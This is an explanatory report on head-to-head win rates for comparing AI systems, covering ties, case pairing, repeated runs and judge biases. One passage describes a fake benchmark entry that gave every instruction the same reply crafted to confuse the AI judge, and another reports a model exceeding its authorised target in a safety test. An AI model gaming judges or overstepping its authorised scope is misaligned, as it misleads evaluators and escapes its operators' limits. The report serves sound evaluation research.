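# Pairwise Win Rates for Comparing AI Systems: Construction, Ties and Comparison with Mean Scores

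## What a head-to-head win rate is

A head-to-head win rate is the share of test cases on which one AI system does better than another. Developers, researchers and the operators of public leaderboards use it to compare systems such as chatbots and translation programs. The usual alternative is a mean score, which is the average of grades given to each answer separately. The two measures can favour different systems even when they are calculated from the same answers.

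Suppose two systems, P and Q, answer the same five questions, and a grader marks each answer from 0 to 10.

| Question | P's score | Q's score | Outcome for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | win |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | win |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | win |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | tie |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | loss |
| Mean | 6.2 | 7.0 | |

Q has the higher mean score, 7.0 to 6.2, but P has the higher win rate. P has three wins, one tie and one loss, so if the tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%, and Q's is 30%. Both results are correct. The mean measures how good a system's answers are on average, on the grader's scale, and P's one terrible answer, to question 5, lowers its mean a lot. The win rate measures how often P's answer beats Q's. Which measure matters more depends on what question 5 was. P is probably the better choice if the question asked for a limerick, but probably not if it asked for the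 dose of a drug.

In this report, a *case* is one test item, such as a prompt, a question, a task or a patient record, that every system in the comparison receives. A *score* is the grade for one answer by itself, and a system's *mean score* is the average of its scores over all cases. A *verdict* is a win, tie or loss for one system against another on one case. The *judge* is the person or model that scores the answers or picks the better of two.

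The opponent can be a *baseline*, one fixed opponent that every system meets. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, used a human expert's finished work as the baseline for each task. A system can also be compared with a *rival pool*, a set of other systems, by averaging its win rates against them. If P's win rate is 70% against Q and 40% against a third system, its average over that pool is 55%.

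Five cases are only a sample, and an evaluator usually wants to know what would happen on the next case. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) therefore defines the win rate as the probability that one system beats the other on a random prompt, with a tie counting as one half.

### Two sources of verdicts

In the table above, the grader marked ten answers one at a time, and the higher mark won each comparison. The other method is to show the judge both answers at once and ask which is better. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) contains prompts of both kinds for an AI judge. With one prompt, the judge sees a single solution and must reply with a number from 0.0 (certainly wrong) to 1.0 (certainly correct). With another, it sees two solutions and must reply "A", "B" or "TIE".

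Computing verdicts from scores has practical advantages. With ten systems, each case needs ten scores instead of 45 pairwise judgments. The evaluator can also use the scores to report a mean alongside the win rate. The verdicts are also consistent within a case. If P outscores Q and Q outscores R, then P must outscore R, whereas a judge who sees only two answers at a time can prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

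A computed verdict can be no finer than the scores behind it. Sood reanalysed a public sample in which a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, had scored 480 chatbot answers, and 61% of the scores were exactly 0.85. Of 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, 23 had equal scores and so tied. In the other 26, the higher score agreed with the grading of a stronger model, GPT-5, 22 times, but 18 of those 22 pairs involved a system labelled "unhelpful". For the two systems that were closer to their opponent, the small model gave different scores in only eight pairs and agreed with GPT-5 on four of them.

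Judges often do better when they see both answers. *MENLO* (2025), a study of answer quality in 47 languages, found that AI judges scored answers more reliably when they read two side by side, with gains of up to 18% in how accurately their scores identified the preferred answer. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another more when they worked on two translations together than when they marked errors in each one alone. However, Sood cites work by Jeong and colleagues arguing that direct comparison can amplify some of a judge's biases.

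### From handwriting to chatbots

The idea that comparing is easier than grading is much older than AI. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. Because an observer shown the same pair twice may choose differently, Thurstone treated the impression a specimen makes as fluctuating around a typical value. The proportion of times an observer prefers one specimen to another then indicates how far apart their typical values are. The simplest version of the law assumes that the fluctuations are independent and equally large for every specimen. Under that assumption, a specimen that wins half its comparisons with another has the same typical value, and one that wins 84% has a typical value higher by about 1.4 times the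 standard deviation of the fluctuations. The law made no provision for judging two specimens equal, so the observer had to choose one.

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model from which most chatbot rankings now derive. It assigns each item a strength and uses those strengths to predict how often one item will beat another. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in 1929, as Bradley acknowledged in *Paired Comparisons* (1982). Bradley came to the subject through taste and smell tests, in which tasters judge more easily when they have only a few samples at a time. In one of his and Terry's examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times, so each diet had ten comparisons per judge. One judge preferred the first diet's pork in one of its ten comparisons, and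 the other preferred it in seven. Pooling their results gives that diet a win rate of 40%, which doesn't reflect either judge's preferences.

Machine translation brought the method to language software. The annual WMT campaign, in which research groups translate a common set of texts, began in 2006 by asking people to grade translations for fluency and adequacy on five-point scales. *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016) reports that the grades were inconsistent, that annotators used the scale in very different ways, and that there was no clear way to combine their marks. From 2007, WMT asked annotators to rank translations instead, typically five at a time, which yields ten pairwise verdicts per ranking. Agreement between annotators stayed fairly low, however, and by 2016 the organisers were planning to try direct grading again, this time on a continuous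 scale.

Chatbot Arena, which opened in spring 2023, then made this kind of comparison popular with the public. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had over 240,000 votes to analyse in *Chatbot Arena*, and a year later *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at more than 3 million.

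The Arena votes also offer some of the best evidence for the old intuition that people compare more consistently than they grade. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, apparently because voters' standards had gone up. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

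### Present uses

Public leaderboards turn millions of such votes into a ranking. IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard on the site now called Arena in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, with 1,527 points to 1,520 for Gemini 4 Argon. On the chess-style scale used for such ratings, a seven-point lead means an expected win rate of about 51%.

Comparing AI work with that of human professionals tests whether it would pass for an expert's. For GDPval, experts in 44 occupations compared unlabelled pieces of work, averaging over an hour per comparison. The best model as of October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same kind of figure to estimate the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, but with an AI judge. For one model, the judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons.

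Developers also test a new model against its predecessor, either directly or through a shared baseline. *Introducing GPT-5.5* (OpenAI, April 2026) reports GDPval win-or-tie rates against human professionals of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. These rates do not show how often GPT-5.5 would beat GPT-5.4 on the same task, because the two models were not compared directly.

The aim of a safety comparison is to find out which of two systems behaves better in the same risky situation, but developers often publish a separate failure rate for each system instead. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that, in one test, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. If each model faced the same cases once, Astra would have 48% wins, 52% ties and no losses. Counting each tie as half a win gives Astra a win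 rate of 74%, which makes the gap look much smaller than failure rates of 0% and 48% do.

### What shapes the number

A win rate measures a system against one opponent or a pool of them, so the first choice is which opponents to use. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues observed that at WMT, a translation system could suffer because chance had matched it too often with a very good rival, or benefit because it had faced many very bad ones. A fixed baseline removes that kind of luck but becomes less informative as models improve. Once most models beat the human professional on most tasks, their win rates cluster near the top. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models, which would keep the test informative but make new win rates incomparable with old ones.

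A win rate depends on how ties are counted. P's three wins, one tie and one loss give a win rate of 60% if the tie counts as zero, 75% if the evaluator drops it, and 80% if it counts as a full success, as it does in GDPval's "wins or ties". The rule can also change which system ranks higher. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, found that one English-to-Czech system led another by 65.6% to 62.1% when ties counted in full, but trailed it by 45.0% to 49.4% on wins alone.

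A verdict also leaves out the size of each difference. Suppose P had scored 7 on question 5 instead of 1. Its mean would rise from 6.2 to 7.4, past Q's 7.0, but its win rate would not change, because 7 against 8 is still a loss. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, found that average scores give more reliable overall rankings but can underestimate a strong model that makes rare, significant errors. P is such a model, and its low average does underestimate it if the error is in the limerick, but looks more like a fair warning if the error is in the drug dose.

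How much an evaluator loses by dropping the sizes of the gaps between grades depends on whether those sizes meant anything. Sood's argument for win rates is limited to cases where a judge orders answers well but grades them badly, so the gaps are mostly noise and little is lost with them. An evaluator can also keep both the order and the sizes, as *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) does by taking a win rate and an average gap on a five-point scale from the same judgments. Sood accepts that win rates are not enough on their own for safety thresholds. For example, a system that exposes nine patient records in every case has a 100% win rate against one that exposes ten.

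## Building a win rate case by case

To build a win rate from scores, an evaluator runs every system on the same cases and scores each answer. The evaluator then records a verdict for each pair of systems on each case and averages the verdicts, first over cases and then over opponents.

Suppose four systems, A, B, C and Z, answer the same ten cases, and a grader marks each answer from 0 to 100.

| Cases | A | B | C | Z |
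|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 82 | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| 9 and 10 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 10 |

B, C and Z each get the same score on every case. A scores slightly higher than B on most cases but does very badly on two. A beats B on seven cases, ties on one and loses on two. It beats C on eight and loses on two, and it beats Z on all ten.

Sometimes a system crashes or runs out of time, leaving no answer to score. The evaluator needs a rule for these cases, ideally chosen before seeing any results. Suppose A's two scores of 20 were crashes. If the evaluator drops those cases, A has seven wins and a tie against B in the remaining eight, a win rate of 94% with half credit for the tie. If the evaluator counts them as losses, the win rate is 75%. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, gives a failed run the same error as a simple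 baseline method. A model that crashes therefore ties with the baseline on that task and still beats any model that did worse than the baseline.

### Rounding and tolerance

A's seven wins over B all depend on treating 82 and 80 as different scores. If the grader's scores are reliable only to within a couple of points, the evaluator might set a tolerance and count any difference of 2 points or less as a tie. A then has no wins, eight ties and two losses against B, and its win rate falls from 75% to 40%. Rounding every score to the nearest 10 has the same effect here.

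Rounding scores and using a tolerance do not always produce the same ties. With rounding to three decimals, 0.8496 and 0.8504 tie at 0.850, but 0.8504 and 0.8506 do not tie, even though they are closer together. A tolerance avoids this problem, but its ties are not transitive. With a tolerance of 2 points, 80 ties with 82 and 82 ties with 84, but 84 beats 80.

Researchers decide what counts as a tie differently depending on where their scores come from. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) rounded all scores to three decimals before comparing their AI research system with published results. Otherwise, the extra decimals in their own scores could have turned ties into wins or losses. *Timestral* (2026), which introduces a family of forecasting models, compares errors before rounding, so only exactly equal errors count as ties. This is reasonable when the evaluator has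 every system's full scores, but it counts even a tiny difference as a full win.

Ties can also come from a case that is too easy. Yu and colleagues excluded one biomedical task from their win rates because its data leaked the correct labels, and five of the seven entries had a perfect score. Those five alone would have produced ten ties among the 21 pairs.

### One opponent, then a pool

For each case, A gets 1 if its score is higher than B's, ½ if the scores are equal, and 0 if its score is lower. With *n* cases, the half-credit win rate of A against B is:

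W(A, B) = (wins + ½ × ties) / *n*

In the example, A's win rate against B is (7 + ½) / 10, or 75%, and B's win rate against A is (2 + ½) / 10, or 25%. The two always add up to 100% because each case is worth one point in total. Yu and colleagues instead count a tie as a win for neither side.

For a pool of *k* rivals, R₁ to Rₖ, the average win rate is:

W(A) = (W(A, R₁) + W(A, R₂) + … + W(A, Rₖ)) / *k*

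It helps to put all the results in a table first. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) describes one in which every pair of systems meets on every shared task and a tie adds 0.5 to each side. In the same format, the four systems have these wins out of ten:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against Z | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
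| A | – | 7.5 | 8 | 10 | 85% |
| B | 2.5 | – | 10 | 10 | 75% |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 10 | 40% |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

The four average win rates have a mean of 50%. This is always true when ties get half credit, so it is a useful check on the arithmetic. A has the highest average win rate even though its mean score, 69.4, is well below B's 80.

Shchur and colleagues use the same two formulas, except that they compare errors, so the lower number wins. They interpret the average win rate as a probability. If someone picks one of A's three rivals and one of the ten cases at random, and breaks ties with a coin toss, A has an 85% chance of winning.

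An evaluator can also pool the verdicts and divide A's total points by its total comparisons, which gives 25.5 out of 30, or 85% again. The two methods agree as long as every pair of systems is compared on the same number of cases. Suppose Z had answered only five of the ten. A's three win rates would still be 75%, 80% and 100%, averaging 85%, but the pooled figure would be 20.5 out of 25, or 82%, because Z, A's easiest opponent, would make up a smaller share of the comparisons.

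### Why the pairing must be by case

B, C and Z each get the same score on every case, so it doesn't matter which of A's scores is compared with which of theirs. With real systems, the pairing usually matters. For example, suppose two other systems, A' and B', are scored on three cases. A' scores 2, 3 and 0, and B' scores 1, 2 and 3. In a case-by-case comparison, A' wins the first two and loses the third, for a win rate of 67%.

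Now suppose that the evaluator loses track of which score belongs to which case, and compares every A' score with every B' score:

| | B' scores 1 | B' scores 2 | B' scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A' scores 2 | win | tie | loss |
| A' scores 3 | win | win | tie |
| A' scores 0 | loss | loss | loss |

A' has three wins, two ties and four losses, so its win rate is 4 out of 9, or 44%. The scores are the same as before, but B' is now ahead. The paired comparisons are the three cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The other six compare A' on one case with B' on a different case.

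Statisticians call the unpaired figure the probability of superiority, or the Mann–Whitney effect. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* defines it as the probability that a random observation from one group is larger than one from the other, plus half the probability that the two are equal. It makes sense for groups that have no natural pairing. In a 1992 example from Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong, a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92% of the time.

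The unpaired win rate is the wrong measure for someone choosing between two AI systems, because whichever system they choose will face the same next case. It mixes the quality of the systems with the difficulty of the cases. Suppose B' scored 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 on a hundred cases, and A' scored one point more on each. A' would win every paired comparison, but its unpaired win rate would be only 51%.

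Both figures in that example favour A'. When they favour opposite sides, as in the three cases above, statisticians call it Hand's paradox, after David Hand, who described it in *On Comparing Two Treatments* (1992). In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (1994), Hand used it as an example of giving the right answer to the wrong question. Hand thought researchers comparing two treatments usually want to know which one a future patient would do better on. The Wilcoxon test, a standard test for two separate groups of patients, instead compares a random patient on one treatment with a random patient on the other. Hand showed that a treatment can have a better than even chance of winning the second comparison but a worse than even chance of winning the first, so the test can favour the treatment that is worse for most patients.

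Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, give an example with six patients. A treatment helps the four men and harms the two women. The women have the best outcomes of all without the treatment and the worst of all with it. If each patient is matched with a similar one, the treatment wins 67% of comparisons. If every treated patient is compared with every untreated one, it wins 44%. If the treatment harms a fraction *h* of patients in this way, its matched win rate is 1 − *h* and its unmatched win rate is (1 − *h*)².

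Doctors can't fully solve this problem, because they can't see how a treated patient would have done without the treatment. To work around this, Even and Josse match patients who are as similar as possible. People evaluating AI systems can give both systems the same prompt and see both results, so they have little reason to use the unpaired figure.

Pairing matters less in some situations. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) notes that guaranteeing agreement between the two figures requires strong assumptions, such as a treatment that changes every patient's outcome by the same amount. AI systems rarely differ so evenly, since one may be better at algebra and another at French. If the scores are pass or fail, however, pairing makes no difference to the half-credit win rate, which equals 50% plus half the difference between the two pass rates either way.

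Pairing never changes a difference in means. A' averages 1.67 and B' averages 2, so B' leads by 0.33 whether or not the evaluator subtracts case by case. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) makes this contrast for medical trials. If an evaluator publishes each system's scores without saying which case each score came from, readers can therefore compare means but can't work out a win rate.

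### Several answers to the same case

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators often run each case several times. They then have to decide whether to average each system's scores on a case before comparing the systems, or to compare individual answers.

Suppose systems D and E each answer one case three times. D scores 9, 9 and 3, and E scores 8 every time. If the evaluator averages each system's scores first, D loses 7 to 8 and gets a win rate of 0% on the case. If the evaluator compares every answer from D with every answer from E, D wins six of the nine comparisons and gets 67%.

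In *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement*, Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues (2024) tested whether extra training improved a model's explanations of its own reasoning. They generated 16 explanations per prompt from each model, and a stronger model scored each one on five criteria, such as clarity and factual accuracy. They then compared every explanation from a trained model with every explanation from the original, which gives 16 × 16, or 256, comparisons per prompt. They calculated the share of wins for each prompt and averaged it over prompts, with separate figures for ties and losses.

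Comparing all pairs is fine here because all the answers are to the same prompt, although it was a mistake with A' and B'. D's first answer has no special connection to E's first answer, so if the evaluator matched them in order, the result could depend on the order in which the answers happened to arrive. Comparing all pairs gives the average result over every possible order.

The better method depends on how people will use the system. Someone who asks once and takes the answer will do better with D two times out of three, so comparing all pairs suits them. Someone who runs the same job every day and cares about the total may prefer E, so averaging first makes more sense. But averaging first can make a small difference look large. If D passed a test 51% of the time and E passed it 49% of the time, with enough runs D would almost always have the higher average and get a full win. Comparing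 all pairs, with half credit for ties, would give D about 51%.

Shchur and colleagues test models on each forecasting task at up to 20 dates and average each model's errors over those dates before comparing models, so a model can win a task while losing on most of the dates.

### Agent harnesses on six benchmarks

In October 2026, *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) used this procedure to compare agent harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a language model to its tools and files, controls what the model sees, and carries out the actions it proposes. The study tested four harnesses (OpenCode, Pi CLI, Codex CLI and DeepAgents) with three models on six benchmarks, which cover work such as fixing software and handling customer requests.

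Each case is one model on one benchmark, which makes 18 cases. Zhang and colleagues ran every task four times and averaged the scores over runs and tasks. Within each case, they compared each harness's unrounded score with those of its three rivals, counting a tie as half a win. For example, they compared OpenCode running Kimi K2.7 only with other harnesses running the same model, such as Pi CLI. They left a fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, out of these win rates because it couldn't handle the images in two of the benchmarks.

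| Harness | Against OpenCode | Against Pi CLI | Against Codex CLI | Against DeepAgents | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | – | 66.7% | 72.2% | 77.8% | 72.2% |
| Pi CLI | 33.3% | – | 47.2% | 66.7% | 49.1% |
| Codex CLI | 27.8% | 52.8% | – | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| DeepAgents | 22.2% | 33.3% | 50.0% | – | 35.2% |

OpenCode is clearly ahead, with the higher average in 39 of 54 comparisons (72.2%). Each comparison uses averages over tasks, so the win rate isn't the share of individual tasks on which OpenCode did better, and a benchmark with 30 tasks counts as much as one with 400.

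Second place is less clear. Pi CLI has a higher average win rate than Codex CLI because it did better against the other two harnesses, but it narrowly loses to Codex CLI head to head, with eight wins, one tie and nine losses. The tie came with Qwen3.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, where each harness succeeded in 102 of 356 attempts. Pi CLI's loss by 11.93 to 11.96 with Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, an office-work benchmark, counts the same as its loss by 12.67 to 87.00 with MiniMax M3 on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts. If Zhang and colleagues had rounded scores to whole points, the ClawMark result would have been a tie and the two harnesses would have finished level head to head.

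The study also shows that the way evaluators combine repeated runs can reverse the result of a comparison. On VitaBench, a test of customer-service tasks, Codex CLI with MiniMax M3 solved 77.5% of tasks at least once in four tries, the highest share of the four harnesses tested with that model. But its average success rate per try was 45.1%, the lowest of the four. Zhang and colleagues used the average, so Codex CLI lost all three comparisons with the other harnesses. It would have won all three if they had counted a task as solved when any of the four tries succeeded.

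Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.5, running in Codex CLI, with a larger pool of every combination of the other models and harnesses. GPT-5.5 won 82 of 88 comparisons, or 93.2%. They report 93.75% because they gave equal weight to each benchmark instead of each comparison, and the pool had 16 rivals on four of the benchmarks but only 12 on the other two.

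## When a judge decides each case

The verdicts in the last section all came from scores. When a judge compares two answers directly instead, the win rate also reflects the judge's preferences.

### The prompt and the allowed verdicts

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used a typical prompt. The AI judge receives a user's instruction and two answers, labelled A and B. It has to check each answer against the instruction's formatting requirements and then reply "A", "B" or, for a tie, "C". The prompt also includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but the judges still favoured wordier answers.

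The verdicts a judge can choose from affect the win rate. If the prompt doesn't allow ties, the judge has to pick a winner even when the two answers are identical. Some prompts offer more than three verdicts. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models propose hypotheses, has five: much better (1 point), better (0.75), about equal (0.5), worse (0.25) and much worse (0). A system rated "better" in every case therefore gets 75%, but would get 100% if the only verdicts were win, tie and loss.

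### Showing the pair in both orders

AI judges often change their verdict when the same two answers swap places. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested this with pairs of very similar answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude v1 for 24%. When the verdict changed, the judge had usually favoured whichever answer came first.

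Two remedies have been suggested for order bias. The evaluator can ask the judge twice, once in each order, and record a win only if the same answer wins both times, and a tie if the verdicts contradict each other. Or the evaluator can ask once, with the answers in random order. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes swapping the order as the most common remedy.

*Before the Action* also asks in both orders, but averages the two verdicts. With win, tie and loss as the only options, the two rules give P this much credit against Q:

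| Verdict with P first | Verdict with Q first | Tie rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 1 | 1 |
| P | tie | ½ | ¾ |
| P | Q | ½ | ½ |
| tie | tie | ½ | ½ |

The rules differ only when the judge picks a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other. In the long run, asking the judge once in a random order gives the same win rate as averaging over both orders. It takes half as many judge calls, but the result is noisier.

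*JudgeLM* (2023) objects that the tie rule doubles the cost without making the judge more reliable. That is true, but the rule prevents either system from gaining an advantage from its position. Its main side effect is to create ties. GPT-4 contradicted itself on 35% of the similar pairs, and all of those would count as ties even if it had never replied "tie". *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of AI judging, treats such a tie as a sign that the judge can't confidently tell the answers apart.

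Judges can also give different verdicts when an evaluator repeats the question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. The answers were close in quality. When the same models scored them separately out of 10, the average gap was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. It took 11 repeats, on average, for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

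Random changes like these pull a win rate towards 50%. A consistent preference does more damage, because it always favours the same system.

### How a small preference becomes a large win rate

If the judge of the ten cases in the last section slightly prefers B's style and adds 3 points out of 100 to each of B's scores, B scores 83 on every case. A's seven scores of 82 become losses, as does its 80, so A's win rate against B falls from 75% to 0%. B's mean score rises by only 3 points. B's results against C and Z don't change, because it was already winning all of those cases.

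Real answers vary more than this. Suppose two systems are equally good on average, and the gap the judge sees between their answers is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the judge adds 1 point for one system's style, that system wins about 69% of cases. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it wins only about 54%. In general, the favored system's win rate is Φ(*b*/σ), where *b* is the size of the preference, σ is the standard deviation of the gaps, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same preference therefore raises the win rate more when the gaps between answers are usually small.

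Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *POLYRATING*, estimated how large such preferences are. They fitted a rating for each model, along with terms shared across models for features such as the length and order of the answers. The typical difference in length between two answers was worth 41 rating points with human judges and 48 with AI judges. Order was worth 38 points with AI judges but less than 3 with people. On the paper's scale, 41 points would turn an even match into a win rate of only about 53%, but the gap between the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena was just 50 points.

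### Correcting for length

Some early AI judges strongly favored longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one by repeating its list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, had the same problem. It gives a model 805 instructions, and an AI judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, which was then GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed.

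To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

Chance of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, with each further increase mattering less. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The adjusted win rate is the average of the fitted regression's predicted probabilities over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero. It estimates what the win rate would have been if both models had written answers of the same length.

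For example, suppose the model term is −0.4, the length term is 0.8 and the instruction term is 0. The total is 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%, so the judge preferred the model's answer only because it was longer.

The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for this increase was fairly weak (p = 0.07). *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the length requested from one model still moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. The method also assumes that the evaluator wants to compare answers as if they were equally long, which may be unfair to a model whose longer answers contain more useful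 information.

Controlling for length did not stop deliberate cheating. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a fake model that gave every instruction the same irrelevant reply, written to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. It got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, while the best verified real model had 57.5%. It also scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto, a similar benchmark. Swapping the order of the two replies did not help, because the fake model's reply worked in either position. The judge was a GPT-4 model from November 2023, so these results don't show how a current judge would respond.

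### Style in current judges

Current judges still respond to style. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) paired each of 200 answers to general-knowledge questions with a version that had the same content plus source labels or other citation-like features. GPT-5.5 chose the version with these features 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not explain the whole effect, and source labels had more influence than added text.

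Telling the judge to ignore citations, the obvious remedy, can make it ignore real differences too. Zhao and colleagues prepared another 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but only one had citations, and it left out or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two human annotators agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 of the pairs. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time. With the strictest prompt, it did so only 2% of the time and called almost all the other pairs ties. If ties count as half a win, the win rate of the system with the complete answers would drop from 100% to about 51%.

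The strictest prompt was a stress test, and Zhao and colleagues don't recommend using it. But a milder prompt, which told the judge to put correctness first, also had a drawback. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer only 71.5% of the time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%. A two-step method worked much better. The judge first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and any gaps, without the citations, and then compared the two records. With this method, all three judges chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time, but it cost more than five times as much as a single comparison.

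### Comparing together or scoring separately

Researchers disagree about whether a judge should compare both answers at once or score each one separately. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tried both methods on the same 7,000 pairs, with GPT-5 as the judge. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it was given both answers and could reply "A", "B" or "TIE", 3.9% tied. GPT-5's agreement with the reference labels, counting a tie as half right, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

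Most of this gain came from pairs that had tied under separate scoring. In 3,662 of those, the reference labels favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it picked a winner in 98% of these pairs and had an accuracy of 78.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The headline figures are somewhat inflated, since 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test, in which the judge had to find the best of four answers to the same prompt. Landesberg reports that GPT-5 achieved 79.8% of the possible improvement over a random choice when it scored answers separately, but 68.6% when it compared every pair. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 26.2% and 12.3%. The tests used only 40 prompts for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1-mini.

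Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better method depends on the answers. They used 1,131 ordinary comparisons and 319 adversarial ones, in which one answer looks impressive but doesn't do what the user asked. The table shows how often each judge agreed with human preferences:

| Judge | Ordinary, together | Ordinary, separately | Adversarial, together | Adversarial, separately |
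|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.7% | 51.6% | 36.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.2% | 61.7% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 67.9% | 54.6% | 77.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 52.3% | 85.9% | 87.8% |

Every judge did better on ordinary pairs when it saw both answers together, but did better on adversarial pairs when it scored each answer separately. On adversarial pairs, the gap between the two methods was much smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that stronger judges are less easily misled.

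Jeong and colleagues also asked the judge to explain its reasoning, and read 100 explanations for wrong verdicts on adversarial pairs. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it. They therefore had the judge assess each answer separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%, but made little difference to GPT-4o's.

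Tripathi and colleagues tested the effect of style more directly. Four open judges from the Llama and Qwen families first chose between pairs of existing answers. The researchers then had a model rewrite each losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when they scored the answers separately.

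In a second test, both answers followed all of the formatting instructions, but one had a more distracting style, so the right verdict was a tie. The answers tied in 85% to 93% of cases when the judge scored them separately, but in only 2% to 7% when it compared them directly.

These findings are more compatible than they seem, because a judge who sees both answers rarely calls a tie. The judge often identifies the better answer when there is one, as in most of Landesberg's pairs, but usually also picks a winner when the answers are equally good, and style can then decide the choice. Separate scoring misses real differences, which moves the win rate towards 50%, while direct comparison can move it towards the system with the more appealing style.

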